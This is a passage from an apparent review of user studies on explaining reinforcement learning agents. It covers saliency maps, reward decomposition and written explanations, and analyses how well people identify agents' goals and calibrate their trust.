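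Later work also suggests that reward decomposition is useful, but that combining it with another kind of explanation may not help further. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested whether people could tell which rewards mattered more to agents in a driving game and in Pac-Man. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both games. Combining it with scenes selected by the HIGHLIGHTS method did no better overall than using it without them, although the combination seemed to help in the driving game when an agent's preferences were nearly equal.

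### Chess puzzles with highlighted pieces

The largest reported benefit of saliency maps comes from a chess study. Puri and colleagues, who introduced SARFA, gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one of three kinds of map, which highlighted the pieces that mattered to the move the chess program Stockfish chose.

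| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Compared with no map, SARFA raised the share of puzzles that players solved by about 16 percentage points, and the Greydanus maps lowered it by the same amount. The paper calls the Iyer maps "marginally better" than no map, but by its own figures players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with them. The researchers report no significance test and don't say how many attempts each percentage is based on.

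If these differences are real, people act on saliency maps, and a bad map can be worse than no map. The researchers observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the tactic.

But solving a puzzle is a different task from judging an agent. Stockfish plays far better than these players, so its move was almost certainly the solution, and a map of the pieces behind that move was a reliable hint. If Stockfish had blundered, an equally faithful map would have highlighted the pieces behind the blunder and misled any player who trusted it. A test of calibration would need positions in which Stockfish was wrong, and players would have to decide whether to accept its move.

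The players also knew chess well enough to see what a highlighted bishop might be doing, which may be why the benefit doesn't seem to carry over to other tasks. When Towers and colleagues showed people SARFA maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked which of four goals it was pursuing, 22.5% of the answers were right, slightly below chance. Stockfish is also not a reinforcement learning agent. The version in the chess study searched possible moves and scored the resulting positions with hand-written rules.

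### Prediction studies from 2025 and 2026

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn from an attribution without the help they normally get from knowing the task. Its 200 participants predicted whether a simulated classifier would label a wavy curve A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip, but the rest of the curve had similar peaks and dips. Each group saw heatmaps that overlapped the relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

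Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, then 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the overlap fell, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with fully correct heatmaps, many people therefore did little better than guessing, and at 70% overlap the heatmaps gave almost no benefit. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Individual participants who predicted well could not always describe the pattern. Of the 51 people with fully correct maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels, but only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks and dips. Some of the others may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. The experiment had no group without heatmaps and no game-playing agent, so it is better evidence of the limits of reading an attribution than of its benefits for supervising an agent.

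The best explanation format may depend on the problem. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted a classifier's decisions about wines or mushrooms. Some saw a weight for each feature, some saw if-then rules, and some saw both. Weights helped most with the wines, where each feature had a fairly steady effect, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where effects were less steady. People found it harder to apply the rules from memory than to read them off the screen, which matters for a supervisor who can't consult an explanation before every move.

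Some studies test people on a simple model that imitates the agent. In their Ms. Pac-Man study, Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants game states together with a decision tree and asked which action the tree would choose. A perfect score would show that people can follow a decision tree, but not that they can predict what the original agent will do, especially since the tree played better than the neural network.

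Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested how well 29 participants could predict an agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and extracted the features the tree used to reach each decision, such as whether a room was unexplored. A language model turned these features into a written explanation. Participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

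The written explanations made the odds of a correct prediction about four times as high as with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. A second look at the problem can't explain all of the improvement, because people who read other kinds of explanation also had a second look and did much worse.

One of those other explanations presented the same list of features as plain text. The odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times higher with the language model's text than with the list. Evidently, knowing which features the imitation checked was not enough. People also needed an explanation of what those features implied about the agent's plan, which viewers of a saliency map have to work out themselves.

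The language model's explanations sometimes included false statements, and participants could not reliably find them, although Zhang and colleagues asked them to mark any errors. Participants also did not significantly prefer the explanations that helped them predict the agent's actions over a version written from examples of its past moves, even though that version helped much less. In interviews, some said that an explanation that didn't fit this agent's strategy could still be valid for another agent.

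## Identifying the agent's goal

In a game like Pac-Man, an agent that collects dots and one that only tries to stay alive may both turn left at a junction. A supervisor who confuses them will wrongly predict what the agent does when a ghost guards the last few dots. In a 2025 study, Towers and colleagues therefore asked people to name the goal itself. People shown saliency maps did no better than chance, yet they were confident in nearly half of their answers.

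### Four agents in one game

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each power pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The researchers included the last agent to find out whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

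They then selected 20 game situations, favouring ones that differed from each other and in which the choice of action mattered greatly. For each situation, they generated explanations of what each of the four agents would do. Every situation therefore appeared equally often with every goal, so a person could not identify the goal from the situation alone. Someone who ignored the explanations would be right 25% of the time on average, even if they chose some goals more often than others.

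Participants saw the screen together with one of four kinds of explanation:

- A video showed what the agent had done in a similar situation in the past.
- A forecast showed the rewards that the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, as a chart with a summary written by a language model.
- A sentence named the agent's next action.
- A SARFA saliency map highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

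The 100 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each answered four questions with each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The order of the explanations was random. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". They were never told whether their answers were correct.

### Accuracy and confidence

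The table counts an answer as confident if the participant chose either of the top two ratings:

| Explanation | All answers correct | Confident answers (of 400) | Confident answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Forecast | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Sentence | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

With saliency maps, participants got 91 of 400 answers right, slightly fewer than the 100 expected from guessing. The difference is too small to show that the maps misled people. If the answers were independent, guessers would end up at least this far from 100 about 30% of the time. Each person gave four answers, which may be correlated, and that would make the estimate even less precise.

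The spread of individual scores also looks like guessing. Among 100 people who guess four times each, about 68 should get at least one answer right and about five should get three or more. With the saliency maps, 67 people got at least one right and five got three or more, so there is no sign of a minority who could read the maps.

A large benefit is unlikely too. Treating the answers as independent, the plausible range for the true accuracy runs from about 19% to 27%.

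Participants' confidence in their map answers was a poor guide to whether those answers were right. Of the 188 confident answers, 45 (23.9%) were right, compared with 17 of the 97 (17.5%) that participants gave when unconfident or very unconfident. Towers and colleagues call the second figure significantly lower, but a difference of six points between groups of this size could easily be chance. Confidence was a better guide with videos, where 57% of the confident answers were right, compared with 38% of the 37 unconfident ones. Even so, participants gave 117 wrong answers with confidence after watching a video.

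These ratings can't show how overconfident people were, but a person has no good reason to be confident in answers no better than guesses.

Participants also rated each kind of explanation as a whole. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same survey in more detail, breaks down accuracy by these ratings. The 46 people who said they had mostly or completely understood the agent's goal from the saliency maps got 24% of their map questions right.

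The ratings would also have been a poor way to choose between the other explanations. Participants rated the forecasts lowest for confidence, ease and understanding, even though they identified more goals with the forecasts than with the sentences or the maps.

### Recognising the agent that tries to lose

Of the four agents, the one that tries to lose a life is the most dangerous to mistake for another. The thesis gives the number of times participants chose each goal for each agent, from which one can work out how often they suspected an agent of trying to lose:

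| Explanation | Suspected the agent that was trying to lose | Suspected one of the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 8% |
| Video | 45% | 10% |
| Sentence | 26% | 20% |
| Saliency map | 16% | 20% |

People were several times more likely to suspect the right agent than a wrong one when given a forecast or a video, but no more likely when given a saliency map.

The forecasts worked here because only this agent expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign of the numbers. For the other three goals, participants who saw forecasts were right just 30% of the time. To tell those goals apart, they had to work out how often each agent would collect its rewards, and one participant wrote that they "didn't understand the graph part".

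### Why the most popular answers were wrong

These are the answers that participants gave with saliency maps. Each row is one agent, and the correct answers are in bold:

| Agent's goal | Answered dots | Answered pills and ghosts | Answered survive | Answered lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | **27** | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Eat pills and ghosts | 25 | **21** | 33 | 20 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | **27** | 16 |
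| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | 25 | **16** |

For every goal, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues think this happened because neural networks use different features to pursue a goal than people expect. Suppose the agent that tries to lose a life relies on the corridors to find its way to a ghost. The map highlights the corridors and the dots in them, and a person concludes that the agent is after the dots. On this account, people interpret the maps consistently, but with wrong assumptions about which features the agent uses.

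The pattern is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If people were guessing among four options, the correct one would fail to come first about three times in four, and would fail to come first for any of the four goals about one time in three.

A mismatch of this kind should also make the answers depend on the agent's goal, even if in the wrong way, so the rows of the table should differ by more than chance. A chi-squared test of whether the goal makes a difference gives a p-value of about 0.2. The most striking entry is that 37 people mistook the agent that was trying to lose for a dot-eater, when about 28 would be expected if the goal made no difference. But one gap of that size is not surprising in a table with 16 entries.

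A simpler explanation is that a map of one decision may contain too little information about the agent's goal. One participant could not tell whether the highlighting marked places to escape to or things the agent wanted to reach. Another complained that the maps "don't show the chronology of movement".

The results for the sentences support this explanation. A sentence such as "move left" highlights no features, so people and the network cannot disagree about which features matter. Yet accuracy was only 28.7%, which is also hard to distinguish from guessing, and the most popular answer was again wrong for three of the four goals. Towers found that in nine of the 20 situations, agents with different goals shared the same best action, so people could not use that action to tell those agents apart, however carefully they thought about it.

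Videos contain more of what people need to infer a goal than saliency maps do, because they show a series of choices and their results. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) offers some evidence that people naturally infer goals from this kind of information. The researchers classified 363 written explanations from people who were learning how a robot chose its actions. In many of them, the writer weighed the costs and trade-offs in the robot's surroundings, as if working back from the behaviour to the reward. A saliency map doesn't show which costs the agent accepted or what it gained in return.

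Showing more maps might not be enough, though. In Huber and colleagues' 2021 experiment, people saw maps throughout several scenes of play, but the maps did not clearly improve their understanding of the agents' strategies. Too little information and a mismatch over features could both contribute.

Towers and colleagues have published the raw data, which could help to separate the two explanations because five people answered each question. If a mismatch misled people, the five who saw the same map should often have chosen the same wrong goal, whereas their answers should be scattered if the map gave them too little information.

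### Where people look and what agents use

Eye-movement studies show that the proposed mismatch exists, whether or not it caused these errors. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' saliency maps with human gaze in six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers made the saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. They estimated human gaze with a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict where an expert player would look.

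The agents' maps had an average correlation with predicted human gaze of 0.17 before training and 0.32 after, which is still low. Random variation between agents can't explain the difference from human gaze, because the maps of agents trained in the same way from different random starts correlated at 0.92. The comparison is approximate, however, since the predicted gaze had a correlation of only 0.56 with real gaze.

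As an agent's maps became more like human gaze during training, its score usually rose too, with an average correlation of 0.81. This gives some support to judging an agent by whether it uses the features a human would. But similarity to human gaze and score both increase with training, so the correlation doesn't show that human-like maps identify the better of two fully trained agents.

An agent's map can also change when its goal does not. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. In Breakout, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 relied mainly on the ball, while one with 0.9999 relied on the display of remaining lives. Both were rewarded with points in the same way, but a viewer comparing their maps might conclude that one agent's goal was to hit the ball and the other's was to stay alive.

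Human players rarely looked at such displays. Guo and colleagues suggest that people remember this information and check it only now and then, so gaze misses some of what they use. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the human player also seemed to attend further ahead than the agent, perhaps because the human reacted more slowly.

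None of this measures what Towers and colleagues' participants believed. Where an expert looks during play may differ from what a survey participant thinks a dot-eating agent should depend on. To test the mismatch directly, researchers could ask people beforehand which objects should matter for each goal, then check whether their errors follow from the differences between those expectations and the maps.

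### Limits of the survey

Participants answered only four questions per kind of explanation, so one mistake changed a person's score by 25 percentage points. Several found the instructions confusing or the images too small, and one wrote, "I feel dumb after that". The survey tested comprehension at the start but didn't check attention later. The average time per answer fell from over 30 seconds on the first question to about 15 on the last. The agents also sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals, which could mislead even a careful viewer.

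These problems probably lowered the scores, but they can't fully explain why the maps failed. In the same survey, the same people identified more than half of the goals from videos.

Experience with AI didn't seem to help either. Across all four kinds of explanation, the 39 participants with some background in AI were right 33% of the time, and the others 36%. This comparison doesn't isolate the saliency maps, and having studied AI was enough to count as a background in it, so specialists who work with such maps might still do better.

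The lack of feedback may matter more. A supervisor who kept watching the agent play could discover that they had misread a map, and might learn to read the maps better or to be less sure of them. The participants had no such opportunity, and their accuracy was about the same on the first question (31.7%) as on the last (30.7%).

The survey apparently had no condition in which people saw the screen without an explanation. This matters little for accuracy, because the balanced design fixes the score without an explanation at 25%, but it leaves no baseline for confidence. Participants were confident in 47% of their answers with saliency maps and in 55% with a sentence that gave them hardly more information. They might have been just as confident with the screen alone. The study therefore shows that people were overconfident when they used the maps, but not that the maps caused the overconfidence.

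### Judging an agent's priorities

In an earlier study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward bars in a driving game and in Ms. Pac-Man, and included groups without explanations. Participants judged one agent at a time. They compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Towers and colleagues incorrectly describe this task as choosing the better of two agents.

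After exclusions, the driving experiment had 127 participants and the Pac-Man one had 159. Some saw only short videos of the agent, with scenes chosen at random or by the HIGHLIGHTS method. Others saw still images of the same scenes with reward bars.

One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of participants who correctly judged its priorities:

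| Scenes | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. People who saw only behaviour may have done worse than that on this difficult comparison, although the groups were small. People who watch an agent may not understand its priorities, particularly when two rewards lead to similar behaviour.

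The reward bars improved accuracy but did not raise confidence, so the researchers would have missed the improvement in understanding if they had measured only confidence. Towers and colleagues cite this study and the one on GANterfactual-RL as further cases of poor performance despite high confidence, but that description leaves out the gain from the bars.

The bars showed the agent's expected reward of each type, which is close to the answer participants had to give. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. They didn't test saliency maps, so their results can't show how much better the bars would do in a direct comparison.

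In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) showed people examples of how a language model's responses changed during training, and asked which of four objectives the training had encouraged. Participants were right 25.5% of the time (no better than guessing) when the examples were selected randomly, and 39.9% of the time when the examples were selected to be varied and to follow the overall trend closely.

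## What a rise in reported trust shows

Researchers often measure trust in an agent by showing participants an explanation and asking them to rate their trust, and they count a higher average as a success. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that researchers usually don't know whether participants should trust the system, and that trust ought to fall if the system is poor. He also points out that these ratings measure the trust people report, not the trust they show by relying on the system.

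In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people judged visualisations of AI systems with and without explanations written by a language model. Their average reported trust was 4.01 with the explanations and 3.76 without.

To find out whether a rise in reported trust is an improvement, an experiment needs agents that differ in competence, a condition without explanations, and a measure of whether trust matches performance. Seven studies of reinforcement learning agents, published between 2019 and 2026, each lack at least one of these.

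### One agent and one set of ratings

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that explained the actions of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The system learned how the agent's actions affected quantities such as the number of supply depots, and used this to answer "why" and "why not" questions. If someone asked why the agent had not built barracks, the system answered that the agent needed more supply depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

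The 120 participants formed four equal groups, one of which saw no explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight clips, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The group that saw the main causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, and the group that saw none averaged 8.53 (p = 0.006). Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group that only watched the game had learned very little.

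The researchers had expected better understanding to promote trust, but the trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, the unchanged ratings may have been appropriate and a large rise would have been a bad result. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with the agent's record, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the ratings were appropriate.

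In the study closest to saliency maps, *Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 24 people watched a robot in virtual reality drive towards a goal among five obstacles. An attribution method scored the robot's distance readings by their influence on its speed, and the display drew a thicker glowing outline around objects with higher scores. Each participant saw the scenes with only the outlines, with only the robot's sensor rays, with both, and with neither.

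Participants ranked the five objects by their importance to the robot. The outlines raised the average rank correlation with the correct order from 0.42 to 0.52, so people ordered about 76% of pairs correctly instead of 71%. But the "correct" order came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so the task tested whether people could read the display, and the researchers describe the gain as expected.

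To measure trust, de Heuvel and colleagues asked participants a single question about how well they thought they could calibrate their trust. The outlines had no significant effect on the answers (p = 0.216). Even a significant rise would have been hard to interpret, because people who trust a robot too much presumably believe their trust is justified.

Feeling well informed can also be misleading. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing. The average was 4.6 with neither aid and 5.5 with either the outlines or the sensor rays alone. People felt as well informed with the rays as with the outlines, but the rays had no significant effect on their rankings.

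*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports interviews with eight experienced players of strategy games. The players saw graphs of how the numbers of different game units influenced one another, then rated three statements about trust. The average ratings were 4.38, 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5, but the players rated no other explanation for comparison. The statements were also more about the explanations than the agent's skill. The highest-rated statement was that the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies, which a player could agree with even if the agents played badly.

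The same players answered questions about what would happen next in the game. They got all eight right with the graphs and four of eight with feature attributions based on Shapley values. This is encouraging for the graphs, but each condition had only eight answers, and the researchers describe the evidence as exploratory.

Qian and colleagues, whose ReShap method imitates an agent with a decision tree, describe a "trust calibration task" in which people watch paired clips of the original agent and its imitation and rate their trust in each. In the study they report, however, 50 participants worked out the tree's action in four game states and then gave one rating, from 1 to 5, of their overall trust in the tree. They did not rate the original agent, and there was no comparison group without the tree.

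Even the paired clips would have been a weak test, because the tree scored about as well as the original agent and calibrated raters would have rated the two equally. It is also unclear which tree people rated, because the four published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree first checks feature 13.

### Higher trust in agents that fail

Two other studies used agents with known weaknesses. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) used agents that played Amidar. An agent played significantly worse when the researchers removed a single enemy from the game. Although it might seem to hide from enemies or dodge them cleverly, it had apparently learned to use them as signals for what to do next.

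The explanation was designed to reveal such weaknesses. A graph showed the error in the agent's estimate of its future reward and how far the current situation was from anything in its training. Coloured borders showed whether the agent would still earn at least 75% of its usual reward after a small change to the board, such as moving the player.

Eighteen people watched three agents, either with this interface or without it. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with the interface and 2.6 without. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, although the abstract describes it as significant. The paper's one-sided test gave p = 0.058, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. Acceptance of the system was significantly higher with the interface, but people's predictions of how the agents would perform were only slightly better. The group with the interface also had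 about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five.

People reported more trust after seeing evidence of brittleness, which could mean that they overrated the agents or that they understood the agents' limits. The trust score combined eight statements, and only a few were about how well the agent played. One was that the participant could tell when the agent deserved trust. A person who had learned exactly when the agents fail should agree with that statement more strongly, which would raise their trust score.

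Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) went further in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* and showed people only failures. They trained four agents to make coffee in a simulated kitchen with a made-up recipe, then changed the surroundings, for example by moving or removing an object. The agents had never encountered such changes and failed every time, as the researchers intended, because they needed failures to explain.

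A *world model* is a network that predicts how actions will change an agent's surroundings. The researchers trained a second model to work backwards from the right action and generate pictures of surroundings that would have led the agent to take it. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and 37 of them, chosen at random, also saw the generated pictures. All participants then tried to identify the cause of the failure by choosing an object and what had happened to it. A random guess had a one in 16 chance of being correct.

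People with the pictures identified 64.9% of the causes, compared with 26.5% for people without them, a large gain in understanding. Those with the pictures also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034), which the researchers had predicted and counted as a success.

Trust and recognition of the causes therefore rose together across the groups, but the researchers don't report whether the participants who found more causes also trusted more. Even if they did, their higher trust might not be appropriate. All the agents failed, so it would be a mistake to be more confident that they would finish the job in a changed kitchen, though more confidence that they would finish it in an unchanged kitchen could be correct. Participants may also have been rating the error reports rather than the agents, since one statement in the trust questionnaire was "I am wary of the tool", and the reports had become more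 useful. A single overall trust score can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Safe and unsafe agents in xSRL

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) did use agents that differed in competence. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced it into harmful actions. One version had no protection, and the other had a safety mechanism that replaced risky actions. The study divided its 270 participants among nine conditions, each pairing one of three safety mechanisms with one of three explanations. One explanation gave the agent's estimated reward and risk at particular moments, another was a graph of its whole strategy, and the third combined the two.

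Participants had to say which agent was safer, and between 40% and 93% were right, depending on the condition. Averaged over the safety mechanisms, 70% were right with the estimates alone, 84% with the graph alone and 81% with both, so adding the estimates to the graph did not help people choose.

These answers can be checked against the truth, which trust ratings usually can't. But every participant saw some explanation and had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. They might have chosen the safer agent just as often from the videos alone. The researchers asked people how confident they were in their choice, but not how much they trusted either agent. Confidence did not closely follow accuracy. In the condition where only 40% chose correctly, 53% of the reported ratings were confident, compared with 43% in a condition where 80%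 chose correctly.

| Study | People | Agents differed in competence | Comparison without explanations | Trust checked against performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | No | Yes | No |
| Druce and colleagues | 18 | Three agents, rated together | Yes | No |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | No, all failed | Yes | No |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | 24 | No | Yes, with the same people | No |
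| Shefin and colleagues | 270 | Yes | No | Only the choice of the safer agent |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CausalXRL* | 8 | No | No | No |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | No | No | No |

### Why one good agent is not enough

Suppose an agent clears 80% of its mazes, and people who watch it play guess 60% on average. Researchers test two explanations, and each raises the average guess to 75%. Both seem to have corrected undertrust.

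Suppose there is also a weak agent that clears 30% of its mazes, and people who watch it guess that it clears 50%. The first explanation lowers this guess to 35%, while the second raises it to 65%. The first gives people information about the agents, whereas the second makes any agent look better. An experiment with only the strong agent would produce identical results for both explanations. A larger sample or a better questionnaire would not help, because the explanations differ only in how they change people's guesses about the weak agent.

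Reported trust can rise while calibration gets worse, as in the numerical problem from the earlier section on calibration. Ratings on a trust scale are even less informative about calibration, because they can't be compared with a success rate.

Testing one bad agent has the same weakness in reverse. Trust in that agent should fall, but it would also fall if the explanation made every agent look doubtful.

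Measuring behaviour instead of opinions doesn't solve this by itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that if a language model is nearly always right, people who accept every answer will be right most of the time. Every kind of explanation then appears to work well, whether or not anyone is evaluating the answers. Similarly, if a game-playing agent rarely failed, a supervisor who never took control would seem to have excellent judgement.

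### What ratings are good for

Collecting trust ratings takes only a few questions at the end of a session, while a test of calibration needs several agents, reliable measurements of each and more participants. Asking people about their trust is also reasonable, because Lee and See define trust as an attitude.

Reported trust also matters in practice. *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023) argues that perceived trust affects whether people accept, adopt and depend on a system. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), trust that doesn't match a system's trustworthiness can lead to disuse as well as misuse. If operators keep switching off an agent that would prevent accidents, an explanation that persuades them to leave it on does some good, even if it teaches them nothing about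 agents in general.

This defence works when someone has already shown that the agent is good and that people trust it too little. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, trace the habit of measuring trust to such a situation. The builders of early expert and recommender systems believed their programs worked and had to persuade a sceptical public to accept them. Researchers kept measuring trust when they moved to neural networks, even though the builders themselves were by then often unsure why their systems worked or how to improve them.

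Davis and colleagues would therefore stop using trust to evaluate explanations, except in long studies of real use. They warn that designing explanations to maximise trust could lead people to trust a system more than they should. Instead, they would compare how well people do a task with and without the explanation. This is a better test of an explanation's usefulness, but the agent must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that simply persuaded people to obey a nearly perfect agent would also improve their results.

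Trust still seems worth studying, because a supervisor's trust probably affects when they intervene, and an experiment can measure whether that trust is appropriate.

### Separating calibration from persuasion

The systematic review defines *warranted trust* as trust caused by a system's trustworthiness. Someone who trusts every agent will be right about a good one, but their trust is not warranted because it would have been the same if the agent had been bad. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it is warranted.

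To test an explanation, researchers can compare a strong and a weak agent, each with and without the explanation. If T is average trust, the quantity of interest is

Gain in discrimination = [T(strong, explained) − T(weak, explained)] − [T(strong, unexplained) − T(weak, unexplained)]

An explanation that only persuades raises trust in both agents equally, so its gain is zero. In the maze example, the second explanation adds 15 points to both guesses, so it has no gain. The first widens the gap between the guesses from 10 points to 40, which is a gain of 30 points.

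A positive gain alone does not show that an explanation improved calibration, so researchers also need the calibration error. The explanation has improved calibration if people's estimates of success move closer to the truth for both agents and the gap between the estimates moves closer to the real gap.

One agent can be enough to test calibration if it succeeds in some situations and fails in others. Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agents would suit this test. Participants could estimate an agent's chance of finishing the task in the original kitchen and in several altered ones, with and without the generated pictures. If the pictures improved calibration, trust would rise where the agent succeeds and fall where it fails. The Amidar agents would also work, since the researchers could already change the board and measure how the agents performed.

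The main difficulty is recruiting enough participants. If each person rates only one agent, detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 128 people in each of the four groups, or 512 in total. If each person rates both agents and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, 64 people with the explanation and 64 without are enough. Of the seven studies, only xSRL had more than 128 participants, but it had just 30 in each condition.

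## How the quality of an attribution changes trust

A good saliency map is faithful, plausible and easy to read, but a map can have one of these qualities without the others. A map that scatters faint colour over the whole maze may reflect the agent's decision perfectly and still leave a viewer unable to tell which object mattered. Researchers can estimate faithfulness by computer, as Huber and colleagues did by uncovering the pixels of Atari screens, starting with the highlighted ones, but an ordinary viewer can judge only whether the map is clear and makes sense.

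### Four kinds of map

If viewers judge a map by its plausibility, their trust should rise after a sensible-looking map and fall after a strange one. Whether that is right depends on the agent:

| Map | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | Trust rises, rightly | Trust rises, wrongly, because the agent uses sensible features badly |
| Faithful but strange | Trust falls, wrongly, because the agent plays well in an unexpected way | Trust falls, rightly |
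| Unfaithful but plausible | Trust rises, and is right only by luck | Trust rises, and the flaw stays hidden |
| Unfaithful and strange | Trust falls for no good reason | Trust falls, and is right only by luck |

Ideally, an unfaithful map would not affect trust, because it contains no information about how the agent decides. Greydanus and colleagues trained a flawed Breakout agent to read hint pixels. Its map was faithful but strange, and many students rightly came to distrust the agent.

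Faithfulness can still improve calibration indirectly, by making the maps of strong and weak agents look different. Suppose that a sensible map raises a viewer's trust by 10 points and a strange one lowers it by 10. If a share p of an agent's maps look sensible, the average change in trust is 10p − 10(1 − p), so

Gain in discrimination = 20 × (p for the strong agent − p for the weak agent)

With a faithful method, perhaps 80% of the strong agent's maps look sensible, compared with 30% of the weak agent's. Trust rises by 6 points for the strong agent and falls by 4 for the weak one, which widens the gap between them by 10 points. If a method produces sensible-looking maps 80% of the time for any agent, trust in both rises by 6 points and the gap doesn't change. If the strong agent relies on features that nobody expects, even a perfectly faithful method can make people worse at telling the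 two agents apart.

### Strange explanations of accurate systems

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied both the accuracy of a classifier and the quality of its explanations. Participants used a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time to help them find offensive tweets. The researchers made the 3% classifier by training the best one on reversed labels. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that most influenced each decision, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights.

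The researchers checked the highlights by giving the classifiers only the four chosen words. The classifiers reached the same decision as before at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and about three quarters of the time with random words.

Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid answers, or about 32 in each of the nine groups. These are their average trust ratings:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
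|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the 76% classifier, while faithful ones left it unchanged. Neither kind of highlight raised trust in any of the classifiers.

The faithful highlights don't seem to have helped people tell the classifiers apart. The gap in trust between the two better classifiers was 0.4 without highlights, 0.1 with faithful highlights and 0.5 with random ones. The differences between these gaps could be due to chance in groups of this size, but they don't suggest that the faithful highlights improved calibration.

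Participants' behaviour was more worrying. They had labelled the same 15 tweets before seeing the classifier's labels, so the researchers could count how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. With the 97%-accurate classifier, participants did this in 36% of possible cases when shown faithful highlights, 17% when shown random highlights and 6% when shown none. Perhaps the words that misled the classifier also misled the participants. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, makes the related point that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong answer. But the classifier was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs validating.

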